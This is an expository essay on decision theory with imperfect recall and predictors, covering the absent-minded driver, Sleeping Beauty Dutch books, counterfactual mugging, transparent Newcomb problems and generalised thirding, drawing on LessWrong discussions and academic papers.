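The converse of the theorem is false. In a comment on the post *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Wei Dai changed the driver's payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the end of the road. The driver should always continue, which gets him 2. But if he expects always to exit, he is certain that he is at the first junction. If he continued, he would exit at the second junction and get 0, so he prefers to exit now and get 1. "Always exit" is therefore ratifiable, though Dai thought this reasoning "obviously crazy".

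A third strategy in the same game, continuing with probability 1/4, is worse still. Continuing with probability p is worth 1 − p + 2p², which has its minimum, 7/8, at p = 1/4. A driver with this strategy gives the first junction a credence of 4/5. Exiting is worth 4/5 × 1 = 4/5, and continuing is worth 4/5 × (1/4 × 2) + 1/5 × 2 = 4/5, so he sees no gain in switching from either act to the other. The worst value of p therefore also passes the test, because the slope of the expected value is zero at this minimum, as it can be at a maximum.

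These are coordination failures, like that of two people who would both prefer a different arrangement but would each lose by moving to it alone. Taylor makes this comparison in her post, and Piccione and Rubinstein give an example in which a player forgets her first move and can get stuck with an inferior pair of actions. An agent that can compare whole strategies picks the best one. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that justifying this choice by its higher ex ante value would be circular. Among other reasons for the choice, he suggested that an agent using the best strategy would not want to modify itself or hide evidence from itself.

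Finding the best strategy can be difficult, though, so the local test has some practical interest. According to *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025), solving a game of imperfect recall is NP-hard even with one player, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Games of perfect recall can be solved in polynomial time. The paper shows how to transform any game without absent-mindedness into an equivalent one with a milder form of forgetting, called A-loss recall, for which efficient methods exist. The transformation itself must be inefficient in some cases, unless every NP problem can be solved efficiently.

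Forgetting can also greatly reduce the player's payoff. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) includes a one-player game in which chance picks one of n possibilities and the player sees the result only at her first move. All her later decisions look the same to her. She can choose correctly at first, but after that no strategy earns her more than 1/n. The ratio between the best results with and without recall can therefore be as large as n.

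### Credences that depend on the strategy

The driver's credence in being at the first junction is 1/(1 + p). It is 1 if he always exits, 3/5 under the best plan and 1/2 if he always continues, so he can't work out the credence until he has a strategy. He can then use thirding to check that strategy, but he couldn't have used it to choose which strategy to check. The two-button and envelope games had the same difficulty.

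Piccione and Rubinstein traced the problem to a departure from Savage's theory, in which states do not depend on acts. Here, whether the driver is at the second junction depends on what the driver did at the first. They suggested that one way out of the paradox would be to stop maximising expected utility at an observation when the probabilities of the situations the agent might be in depend on the action chosen there.

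*The Forgetful Passenger*, by Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), describes a passenger who has no influence on where he goes. His car leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two indistinguishable junctions. He may buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car reaches the end of the road. At the start, the chance of that is 1/4, so the ticket has an expected loss of $5. At a junction, he has credence 2/3 that he is at the first junction and 1/3 that he is at the second. The chance of reaching the end is now 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so the ticket has an expected gain of about $3.33.

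The passenger wouldn't buy a ticket at the start, even though he knew then that he would reach a junction and buy one there. This is because buying at every junction leaves him with two tickets whenever the car reaches the end. He loses $30 half the time, loses $60 a quarter of the time, and gains $140 a quarter of the time, for an average gain of $5. The fair price for such tickets is $33.33, and Aumann and colleagues take this to imply that his credence that he is at the first junction must be 2/3.

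The price shows less than that because, like Beauty's, it also reflects how often he buys. Still, the passenger's case is much better for thirding than the driver's. The passenger's credences don't depend on what he decides to buy, and each ticket pays the same whatever he does at the other junction, so he can calculate the weights first and then use them to choose. Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* extends the point to additive games, in which the total payout is the sum of the payouts from separate decisions. Causal agents who use thirding maximise their ex ante expected payout in these games, and halfers sometimes fail to.

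The driver's expectations rise in the same way as the passenger's. His plan is worth 4/3 in the bar, but once he reaches a junction, thirding gives it a value of 8/5. Adam Grove and Halpern pointed out that he would then refuse an offer of 4/3 to quit, even though he considered that a fair price before he set out. Refusing isn't a mistake, because the rest of the drive is worth 4/3 from the first junction and 2 from the second, so accepting at the second would cost him money. The value of 8/5 is the average of these two values over all his visits to junctions, whereas 4/3 is the average over drives.

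Grove and Halpern also examined a measure that divides the probability of each complete drive equally among the junctions on it. Under this measure, a strategy's expected utility at a junction equals its expected utility when the driver evaluates it in the bar.

### Evidential choice with halfing

Dividing a drive's probability equally among its junctions amounts to halfing. Combined with evidential decision theory, halfing also endorses the driver's best plan. Suppose that he considers continuing with probability p and takes this as evidence that he does so at both junctions. He gets home with probability p(1 − p), and there are two junctions on that route, so halfing assigns p(1 − p)/2 to being at each of them on a drive that ends at home. Likewise, it assigns p²/2 to each junction on a drive that ends at the motel. The expected utility is

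4 × [p(1 − p)/2 + p(1 − p)/2] + 1 × [p²/2 + p²/2] = 4p − 3p²,

which is V(p) again. The driver therefore picks p = 2/3. With Dai's payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, he would always continue, because he doesn't treat his choice at the other junction as fixed.

Caspar Oesterheld gave a general derivation in the comments on Taylor's post. Halfing divides each history's probability among copies, and an evidential agent undoes this division by adding up the expected utility over those copies. The agent also divides by the probability that the observation occurs at all, but that probability doesn't depend on what the agent would do on that observation, so the ranking of actions stays the same. Oesterheld credited Rachael Briggs with showing in *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010) that evidential choice with halfing and causal choice with thirding both give ex ante optimal results in a class of cases.

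Dai asked whether there was any point in splitting the probabilities among copies only to add them up again. Oesterheld answered that the only point was to obtain a version of evidential decision theory, which traditionally includes beliefs about one's location. He thought the step was mathematical nonsense. He thereby conceded that the halfing credences are not needed to find the best action.

The other two combinations of decision theory and credence fail in the driver's original problem:

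| Decision theory and credence | Probability of continuing | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, thirding | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Evidential, halfing | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Causal, halfing | about 0.74 | about 1.32 |
| Evidential, thirding | about 0.53 | about 1.28 |

In the causal rows, the probability is the only ratifiable one. In the evidential rows, it is the one with the highest expected utility when the credences vary with p. An evidential thirder counts a long drive twice, once because it contains two junctions and again because his choice is evidence about both. He maximises 2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p). Because the denominator also grows with p, he values long drives too little relative to the best plan. A causal halfer makes a smaller error in the opposite direction.

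As in Beauty's case, good results support a decision theory and a rule for credences only as a pair. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines two equilibrium concepts as alternatives to ex ante optimality. One combines evidential decision theory with generalised halfing, and the other combines causal decision theory with generalised thirding.

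The two pairs are not equivalent. As Dai pointed out, an evidential agent of Oesterheld's kind coordinates all the copies that make the same observation, which a causal agent can't do, but it still takes its responses to other observations as given. Suppose one copy of a program sees red and another sees green. They earn 2 if both press a button, 1 if neither does and 0 otherwise. A program that expects not to press when it sees one color prefers not to press when it sees the other, so both evidential and causal agents may settle for 1, and only comparing whole strategies guarantees 2.

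Preferences over strategies don't settle the location probabilities either. The highway can be replaced with two rooms, with a copy certain to run in each. The copies earn 0 if both exit, 2 if only one exits, and 1 if both continue. Continuing with probability p is then worth 2 × 2p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p², the same as on the highway. This is in effect Gilboa's version of the driver's problem, in which each of the two agents is equally likely to come first.

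An agent would rank the strategies the same way in both problems. But the credence in being in the first room is 1/2 for every p, while the credence in being at the first junction is 1/(1 + p). At p = 2/3, each act is worth 4/3 in a room and 8/5 at a junction. An observer who knew only how much the agent valued each strategy could not work out which credence was correct. That also depends on how often each situation occurs, which is part of the problem's description.

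Halfing and thirding agree when no history contains the same observation twice. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that their two definitions of consistent belief coincide in this case. Much of the recent work on computing solutions makes this assumption. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026), for example, assumes that players know how many actions have already occurred, which rules out absent-mindedness. Such results are useful for teams and for simplified models of large games, but they have little bearing on a program that runs several times on the same input.

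Some work on games with many players still allows absent-mindedness. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to such games and proves that every finite game has an equilibrium when each player treats her behaviour at other points as given. The driver's calculation therefore applies beyond the highway example, though an equilibrium, like a ratifiable strategy, can be far worse than the best the players could achieve together.

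### Sure losses

Philosophers have tried to settle which credences are right with Dutch books, sets of bets that an agent accepts one at a time although together they guarantee a loss. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a similar trap for halfers. In a problem with the same structure as Beauty's, someone offers the agent a bet at each waking that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A halfer who considers each bet on its own accepts it, so she wins $1.10 in total after heads and loses $2 after tails.

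Adding a bet on Sunday, before the toss, turns this into a Dutch book. She would accept a bet that wins $1.50 on tails and loses $1.30 on heads. Together with her later bets, it leaves her 20 cents poorer after heads and 50 cents poorer after tails. This Dutch book works against a halfer who reasons causally. An evidential halfer would avoid the loss by rejecting the later bets. She would expect that if she accepts at one tails waking, she accepts at both, so she would value acceptance at 1/2 × 1.10 − 1/2 × 2 dollars, which is negative.

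Evidential agents are also vulnerable to a Dutch book, which Conitzer published in 2015 as *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. As Oesterheld explains in the comments on Taylor's post, it uses decision points where the agent's observations differ but her situation is otherwise symmetrical. Oesterheld's derivation does not account for dependence between her choices at such points, so it no longer holds if she takes her act on one observation as evidence of what she does on the other.

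The loss can arise as follows. After heads, Beauty wakes once, in a white or a black room with equal probability. After tails, she wakes once in each. When she sees white, both halfing and thirding give tails a credence of 2/3. At every waking, she may take a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads. Because the rooms are symmetric, she expects to make the same choice in either, so she values accepting at 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = 1/3 of a dollar and accepts. She then wins $2 after tails and loses $3 after heads. If on Sunday she also takes a favourable bet that wins $2.80 on heads and loses $2.50 on tails, she loses $0.20 overall after heads and $0.50 after tails.

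She has counted the second waking twice. The colour she sees raises her credence in tails because tails guarantees a waking in that colour, and she then also credits her choice with the winnings from the bet in the other colour. A causal thirder counts only her current bet, so she refuses it. Oesterheld proposed that an evidential agent should identify with everything whose behaviour is perfectly correlated with her own. She would then treat the white and black rooms as the same situation, return to a credence of 1/2 and also refuse the bet. This remedy works by making her ignore the colour of the room, which makes her similar to someone who chooses a strategy before seeing it.

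Causal thirders can also lose money for certain, because strategies other than the optimal one can pass the causal test, and an agent may settle on one of them. Korzukhin's *A Dutch Book for CDT Thirders* (2020) argues against combining causal decision theory with thirding, and a commenter on Taylor's post noted that both Korzukhin and Aumann, Hart and Perry give examples of such strategies. Suppose that two copies each decide whether to sign a contract. If neither signs, they lose nothing. If one signs, they lose $3 in total, and if both sign, they lose $2 in total. A causal agent who expects her counterpart to sign prefers to sign as well, so "always sign" is ratifiable and loses $2 every time.

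Her credence in being the first copy is 1/2 under either rule. A different credence would not help her, because the total is the same whichever copy she is. To do better, she would have to stop treating her counterpart's signature as fixed.

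## Predictors and branches that did not happen

When an agent is copied, its choices in two places depend on each other because the same program makes both. A predictor can create the same dependence between the two outcomes of a coin toss, even though only one of them happens. Nesov therefore told Dai, in his first comment on *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, that the problem affects "any kind of uncertainty". He already had an example from a March 2009 post.

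### Counterfactual mugging

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a predictor named Omega, whom everyone knows to be honest, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the two will never meet again.

Before the toss, a strategy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a strategy of refusing has an expected value of zero. After tails, paying only loses the agent $100. An agent who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused, and would then pay to avoid the penalty. Nesov rules this out by having Omega explain the game only after the toss.

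According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing to pay, while updateless decision theory recommends paying. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent's choice gives her no evidence that she will get a prize, because she has already seen tails and knows she won't.

The coin's probability of 1/2 is still a good forecast, since Omega will ask about 500 of every 1,000 players for money. A player who has been asked should be certain of tails, and she can pay without believing anything false about the coin. But neither 1/2 nor 1 works as a decision weight. When the walker decided about her umbrella, she weighted what would happen to her under a forecast by the probability of that forecast. After tails, the player who pays loses $100, which is still a loss when multiplied by any positive weight. The weight would have to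 be −49.5 to turn that loss into a gain of $4,950.

Planning and updating can disagree even when separability holds, as a symmetrical version of the problem devised by a LessWrong contributor shows. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and then gives the agent $10,000 if she would have paid on the other result. Paying on both results is worth $9,900, paying on only one is worth $4,950, and never paying is worth nothing. Each instruction to pay adds $4,950 whatever the other instruction is, so the value of a strategy is a sum with one term for each observation. But paying costs $100 on either observation, because the money it earns arrives in the other branch. For planning and updating to agree, each term must also include only what happens at its own observation.

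In this version, an agent who pays on both results gets $9,900 however the coin lands, and an agent who ignores the other branch gets nothing. This is a stronger case for paying than the original because it does not depend on any prior for the coin. A critic can reply that someone who is sure she would respond the same way to both results may treat her payment as evidence of the prize, which turns the problem back into Newcomb's. Raising the price to $200 after tails makes the two requests different and weakens that inference.

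### Reasons to pay and to refuse

In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, the most popular argument for paying concerned character. Suppose Omega said that it would have handed over $10,000 had it not predicted a refusal. Anyone would then wish to be the sort of person who pays, and to be that sort of person, they have to pay when asked. An objector replied that the chances are no longer equal, because the coin has already landed on the losing side. This objection seems right as far as it goes. The argument shows that a disposition to pay is worth having, but we need a further premise to conclude that the agent should act on it once doing so can only cost her money. Defenders of resolute choice need a similar premise.

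Another commenter gave an everyday example. A company is selling the last two tickets in a draw for $10,000, at $100 each. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Most people would repay him. Other readers pointed out that you have a friendship with Bob to protect and may want him to do the same again. The story also doesn't include the condition that Bob would have kept the prize from a friend who wouldn't have repaid him. So people's willingness to repay Bob is only weak support for paying Omega.

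A third commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A strategy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars and a strategy of refusing is worth 10,000p, so paying is better if p is below about 0.33. (The thread's answer is 9/29, or about 0.31, for a payment of a tenth of the prize.) An updateless agent still uses p after Omega has stepped out of the box, even though she then knows that No-mega isn't there. One reader found this obviously wrong and asked why anyone would use an old prior instead of a current posterior. The answer has to be that No-mega's payment would have depended on the instruction she is now carrying out.

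This leaves open which old prior she should use. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a post of July 2009, asks where the two 0.5s in the calculation come from. The agent never held these probabilities while playing, since she first heard of the game after the toss. She would have held them if someone had described the game to her earlier. Judged in advance, paying is better whenever the probability of heads is above 1/101, so it is better under most priors. But Nesov stipulates that the coin is deterministic, and someone who had calculated its path beforehand might have given heads a probability of 0.001. By that prior, paying is worth 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90. An updateless agent therefore needs a reason other than the coin's fairness to prefer an ignorant standpoint to a better informed one.

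### Observations that depend on the strategy

In counterfactual mugging, the probability of tails is the same whatever the agent would do, but in a variant of Newcomb's problem, the probability of what the agent sees depends on what it would do. Both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see whether the second one contains the $1 million. The predictor has put the money there only if she expected the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full.

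A strategy now needs an instruction for a full box and another for an empty one. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* names the four possibilities. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, they compare as follows:

| Strategy | On a full box | On an empty box | Probability of a full box | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | take one | take one | 0.9 | $900,000 |
| Conformist | take one | take both | 0.9 | $900,100 |
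| Two-boxer | take both | take both | 0.1 | $101,000 |
| Rebel | take both | take one | 0.1 | $100,100 |

The probability that the agent sees a full box is 0.9 under two of the strategies and 0.1 under the others, so the problem doesn't determine it until someone specifies a strategy. Once the strategy is fixed, the probability is an ordinary forecast that an onlooker could bet on. The value of a choice after one observation also depends on what the agent would do after the other. Taking both boxes when the second is empty adds $100 to the expected payoff if the agent would leave the $1,000 when the second box is full, and $900 if the agent would take both.

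An agent who sees the full box gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. Causal and evidential agents who reason from that point take both, and *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* reports the common view that they therefore fail to become millionaires. The post also considers the defence that an evidential agent would commit herself beforehand to taking one box, but she could do so only if she understood the whole problem and had a chance to commit before she saw the boxes. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* contrasts both theories with what it calls logical decision theories, which include the updateless theory and recommend taking one box.

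If the predictor is perfect, a two-boxer never sees a full box, so that observation has probability zero under her strategy. Yet her instruction for what to do if she saw one costs her $999,000. An agent would lose the same amount if she left out instructions for events she was certain would not occur.

Arbital adds an example in which the agent's strategy directly sets the probability of what she observes. She has until evening to choose, and she decides to take only the full box if the stock market rises that day and both boxes otherwise. A predictor who can foresee both the market and her choice fills the box only if the market is going to rise. The probability of a full box therefore equals the probability of a rising market, and seeing the money tells her that the market will rise, which could be worth more than $1 million.

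### Programs that other programs can read

Nesov remarked that his short computer programs make it trivial to build an equivalent of counterfactual mugging, so the problem doesn't require Omega's fanciful powers. Suppose a short program returns "pay" or "refuse" when its input is "tails", and a second program holds a copy of its text. Since the first program stops after a few steps, the second can prove which answer the first would return. If the coin lands heads, the second program awards the prize only if that answer is "pay", and nobody ever runs the first program on "tails". The first program's text exists however the coin lands, which is enough to connect the two branches.

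A sceptic in the discussion of *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* used programs to argue the opposite. Suppose you must write a program that prints 0 or 1, and you lose $100 if it prints 1. The best program prints 0. In a second task, printing 1 wins $10,000 or loses $100 with equal probability, so the best program prints 1. He argued that an agent faces the first task if it has seen tails and the second if it hasn't, so it is a mistake to look for one program that is best for both.

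Nesov replied that you could have written anything before the toss that you could write after it, by putting it in a clause that applies only if the coin lands tails. Whatever a person does after tails, she is in effect carrying out such a clause, even if she never deliberately chose it.

The disagreement depends on what the predictor examined. If Omega read a program on Monday and its author can replace it on Tuesday in a way Omega did not foresee, the author faces the first task and should print 0. If Omega also analysed the author, it predicted any replacement, and an author who would print 0 on Tuesday misses the prize after heads. The puzzle specifies the second case, but an actual agent would rarely be sure of being in it. When the sceptic asked for a mathematical statement that would give the theory some nontrivial application, Nesov admitted that this was work in progress.

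### Trade between possible worlds

Nesov thought that possible worlds could "trade with each other". In his example, history forks into two worlds, each with probability 1/2. Agent A develops in one and agent B in the other. Each can produce U1 units of what it values itself or U2 units of what the other values, where U2 is larger than U1. Each agent's expected utility is U1/2 if both produce what they value themselves and U2/2 if both produce what the other values.

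With U1 = 1 and U2 = 3, A's expected utility before the fork is:

| | B serves itself | B serves A |
|---|---|---|
| A serves itself | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| A serves B | 0 | 1.5 |

One reader objected that B isn't present in A's world, so nothing A does there can be of any use to B. Nesov answered that utility measures how good things are by an agent's own standards, and the agent doesn't have to receive anything. If B doesn't care what happens in A's world, A can't produce anything B values there, and they have nothing to trade. But being absent from a world doesn't give an agent a reason not to care about it. Few people would accept a penny a day for life if it meant that, after their own death, everyone else would be tortured forever. The reader conceded the point.

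Another critic had argued that the agent in counterfactual mugging should keep her $100 because the game is over. He replied that Nesov's example is just a prisoner's dilemma with the prisoners in different worlds instead of different cells. The table supports this, since A does better by serving itself whatever B does. He said that rational agents would gain if they all cooperated, but that this doesn't make them cooperate, and that Nesov had supplied no mechanism. Nesov had, however, required that each agent be able to tell, as Omega can, whether the other would keep to the deal. This condition makes the deal an exchange rather than an unconditional gift. It doesn't explain how two agents reach an agreement when each is waiting on a prediction of the other. The example therefore shows what a successful trade would achieve, but not that one would take place.

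Dai drew the radical conclusion that if the argument works for two worlds, all sufficiently intelligent agents in all possible worlds should settle on one compromise among their preferences, and that the compromise need not take the form of expected utility. Nesov said the agents would not have to change what they want, because a cooperating group can be described equally well as several agents or as one. He required that the arrangement improve on what any smaller group could achieve by cooperating on its own. Dai compared this to the core in cooperative game theory, the set of agreements that no subgroup could improve on by leaving to make its own.

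Dai also asked whether probabilities had any role left in such a theory. They do, because they affect bargaining power. If A's world in the example above has probability q, trade changes A's expected utility from q to 3(1 − q) and B's from 1 − q to 3q. Both gain only if q is between 1/4 and 3/4. An agent in a very improbable world can offer little, because whatever it makes for the other is unlikely to exist.

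Nesov applied this to artificial intelligence. A machine indifferent to people might spare something for humanity in return for what a friendly machine would have done for it if people had built that one instead. The amount would depend on how likely people had been to build the friendly one. A reader asked from what starting point anyone could calculate that likelihood, since at an earlier point there was also some probability that humans would never evolve, and the preferences of all the agents that might have existed would outweigh ours. Nesov replied that agents can only deal with counterparts whose existence and intentions they can identify, and that a shared history helps. This reduces the number of agents to consider, but the weights still depend on how much history the agents agree to treat as unsettled, as with the deterministic coin.

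### Being the simulation

If Omega predicts people by simulating them, a causal agent might avoid these difficulties by recognizing that she may be a simulation when Omega asks her for $100. Suppose that after heads Omega runs one simulation and tells it that the coin landed tails. The agent then hears the request either as the simulation after heads or as the real person after tails. The expected number of each is 1/2, so thirding and halfing both give her a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation. If she is the simulation, paying causes Omega to give the real person $10,000. Otherwise, paying costs her $100. Paying is therefore worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as before the coin toss.

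On this account, hearing that the coin landed tails doesn't prove that it did. The weight on heads is again a credence, and causal reasoning leads the agent to pay. This requires her to care about the real person's money, not only her own, even if she is a simulation that will exist for ten seconds.

The credences also depend on how Omega works. If Omega simulates the agent before every toss, thirding gives probability 1/3 each to being the simulation before heads, the simulation before tails and the real person after tails. Paying is then worth (10,000 − 100)/3 = $3,300. This is two thirds of the strategy's average gain of $4,950, because the agent hears the request 1.5 times on average, but it has the same sign. A causal agent who uses halfing gives probability 1/2 to being the simulation before heads and 1/4 to each of the other two situations. With a prize of $100 and a price of $150,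 she would value paying at $12.50, although the strategy loses $25 on average.

A contributor to LessWrong raised a harder case. Omega charges $101 after tails, offers only $100 after heads, and runs two simulations after heads. An agent with a credence of 2/3 in being a simulation seems to have reason to pay, since 2/3 × 100 exceeds 1/3 × 101, but the strategy loses 50 cents on average. The reply was that neither simulation determines the prize by itself. If Omega bases the prize on one of the two simulations, chosen at random, each controls only $50 in expectation, and refusing has the higher expected value. If Omega awards the prize only when both simulations pay, an agent who expects to pay will treat each simulation's choice as decisive. "Always pay" is then ratifiable, even though refusing is the better strategy.

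The result is more surprising when the boxes are transparent. Suppose a perfect predictor shows a simulation of the agent a full box, then fills the real box if the simulation takes only that box and leaves it empty otherwise. An agent who expects to take both boxes knows that the real box will be empty. If she sees a full box, she should conclude that she is the simulation. Leaving the $1,000 would then cause a gain of $1 million, so taking both boxes is not ratifiable.

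### Dorothea and Theodora

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this approach extends. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, for an agent with a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation, taking only the closed box is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. The approach can also handle a predictor who is right 75% of the time, by treating her as simulating the agent half the time and guessing otherwise. But other people's behaviour may depend on the agent's in more complicated ways.

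In their setting, the agent chooses a probability for each action. The world contains "dependants", such as predictors or relatives who think like her, and a dependence function F maps her probabilities to each dependant's. The value of a strategy is its expected utility given that she adopts it and the dependants respond according to F. This is an evidential standard. If a predictor had relied on the agent's genes, a causal agent planning after her birth would see no benefit in committing to take one box.

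Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora will decide twice, with a drug to make her forget the first occasion, and she counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 0 if only Dorothea does and 2 if neither does. She believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

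F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Dorothea's strategy is then worth 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², where F(p)² is the chance that Theodora cooperates twice.

Nobody in the story simulates anyone, but Dorothea can pretend otherwise. Suppose that on each occasion Theodora runs three simulations of her and finds out what the majority do. She does the same with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. This yields exactly F(p). There are now six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so thirding gives her a credence of 1/7 in being herself. By causal reasoning, cooperating is better than defecting by

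6/7 × 4F(p)p(1 − p) − 1/7 × 2.

The difference is zero at p ≈ 0.36 and p ≈ 0.88, so both values are ratifiable. Always defecting is also ratifiable, because the first term is zero at p = 0.

| Probability of cooperating | Ratifiable? | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | yes | 1.68, the lowest possible |
| about 0.88 | yes | 2.19, the highest possible |
| 1 | no | 2.08 |

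The best strategy passes the test, and so do some worse ones, as with the absent-minded driver. This is because the expression above is the slope of the strategy's value divided by 7, the number of copies.

### Which predictors fit the model

A dependant can be modelled as running a fixed number of simulations only if F is a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities that can be written without negative coefficients. Cooper and colleagues show that, with two actions, this excludes a predictor who does something with probability 4p(1 − p). The predictor would be certain to do it if the agent tossed a fair coin, and certain not to if the agent always chose the same action. But simulations of an agent who tosses a fair coin sometimes all produce the same action, and the predictor could not then distinguish that agent from one who always chooses that action.

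In a second version of the story, a drug makes Dorothea act at random a fifth of the time, and F(p) is the square root of 0.8p + 0.1. Always cooperating is best, with a value of 2.9. A square root is not a polynomial, so no fixed number of simulations can reproduce it exactly. Theodora could approximate it as closely as desired by running N simulations and responding to the proportion that cooperate. For large N, always cooperating is the only ratifiable strategy.

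The paper's general method, Generalised Generalised Thirding, does without simulations. It applies whenever F is differentiable, meaning that small changes in the agent's strategy have approximately proportional effects on each dependant. The credence in a situation is proportional to

ρ × (expected number of visits to that situation),

where ρ measures how strongly the dependant who acts there responds to small changes in the agent's strategy. An exact copy can have ρ = 1, which gives ordinary thirding. The method also specifies what a dependant does if the agent, supposing herself to be that dependant, takes a given action. With these credences, the result for exact copies carries over to all such dependants, so the best strategy is always ratifiable for a causal agent.

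In the drug version, Dorothea can use ρ = 0.8 for herself and ρ = 2 for Theodora. Her credence in being herself is then 0.8/(0.8 + 2 × 2) = 1/6. If she cooperates, she loses 2 if she is herself and gains 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 if she is Theodora on either of the two occasions. Her expected gain from cooperating is therefore 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6.

The method fails if a predictor's response changes discontinuously. In the paper's example, a demon poisons a bottle of wine if it predicts that the agent will drink with any positive probability. Drinking unpoisoned wine is worth 1, abstaining 0 and drinking poisoned wine −100, so the best strategy is never to drink. An agent who expects to follow this strategy can be sure that the wine is safe. If she is the real agent, drinking would gain her 1. If she is the demon's prediction, her choice makes no difference, since the real agent will abstain. She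 therefore prefers to drink if her theory of self-locating belief gives some credence to her being the real agent and none to situations that cannot arise under her strategy. Cooper and colleagues prove that no theory with these two features can always endorse the best strategy.

Such predictors are easy to imagine because they could use proof instead of simulation. Someone who reads a short program may be able to prove that it never returns "drink", while no finite number of simulations could distinguish an agent who never drinks from one who drinks once in a trillion times. So in Nesov's own example of how branches come to interact, self-locating credences may not be enough to compare strategies.

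### Credences without a simulation

If Omega predicts by proof, or Theodora merely resembles her sister, no simulation exists that the agent could be. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction anyway. Perhaps she should decide whether something is herself only by how it behaves, and a perfect prediction behaves exactly as she does. They are looking for beliefs that justify the best strategy as well as produce it.

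Dorothea's credence in being herself is hard to accept as a belief, because the same problem allows many values for it. In the first version of the story, Theodora could run a fourth simulation on each occasion and ignore it. Nothing she did would change, but the credence would fall from 1/7 to 1/9. In the second version, it is 1/6 with the weights above. A model that matches Theodora's behaviour only near the best strategy gives 1/3, and the model with N simulations gives 1/(2N + 1), which approaches zero as N grows. All these values support cooperation. If they were beliefs about where Dorothea is, at most one could be right, and she would have no way to find out which. The variation is harmless if they are decision weights, because in each model a different estimate of what her act achieves there compensates for the different credence.

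Evidence also has the wrong effect on these probabilities. Suppose the twins wear shoes of different colours. Dorothea sees that hers are red and knows that Theodora's are blue, so she has no ordinary doubt about which twin she is. With zero credence in being Theodora, she should defect according to causal reasoning. But her sister's choice depends on hers as much as before, so cooperating is still the best strategy. To keep cooperating, Dorothea must give positive weight to being Theodora, even though she can see that she isn't. The paper leaves observations out of its basic setting partly for this reason.

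## Models that give the probability of outcomes under each strategy

Dorothea doesn't need a credence in being her sister if she already knows how likely each outcome is under each of her strategies. She can multiply those probabilities by her utilities and compare the totals. The main working proposal for updateless choice generalises this. A modeller gives observations no unconditional probability and instead specifies, for each strategy s, the probability of every complete history h, meaning everything that happens from start to finish. The value of a strategy is then

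V(s) = Σ P(h | s) U(h),

where U(h) is the utility of the whole history.

An observation o still has a probability under each strategy, which is the total probability of the histories in which it occurs. For the walker, the forecast "rain" has probability 0.58 under all four strategies, so she can give its probability without specifying a strategy. An agent facing transparent boxes has to specify one, because a full box has probability 0.9 under two strategies and 0.1 under the other two.

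*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, by the LessWrong contributor AlephNeil (2010), explains the theory using a game tree. At some branching points the player acts, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. At the rest, a mechanical predictor responds to what the player's strategy prescribes for some observation, even if she never makes that observation. Once she fixes a strategy, every branch and every path through the tree has a definite probability.

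One of AlephNeil's examples is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert with no money on her. He will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him when they arrive. Being rescued is worth 10 to her, paying costs 1, and staying in the desert is worth 0. If the driver is right nine times in ten, the model looks like this:

| Strategy | Rescued and pays (9) | Rescued, doesn't pay (10) | Left in the desert (0) | Value |
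|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A traveller who has reached town and considers only what can still happen keeps her money, because keeping it gives her 10 and paying gives her 9. An updateless traveller pays, because the strategy of paying has an expected value of 8.1, compared with 1.0 for the strategy of keeping the money.

AlephNeil also argued that once the strategy is fixed, the probability of being a particular copy has a single correct value. His method gives each run of the program its own random number between 0 and 1 as part of what it observes. Beauty wakes twice after tails and once after heads, so any given number is twice as likely to turn up after tails, and her credence in heads is 1/3. He admitted that he had no absolute justification for this method. Someone could instead pick a history at random and then a waking within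 it, which gives 1/2. He later withdrew the claim because he thought he could construct a continuous series of cases from one where the answer is plainly 1/3 to one where it is plainly 1/2. His proposal doesn't depend on the claim, since neither credence appears in the formula for V(s).

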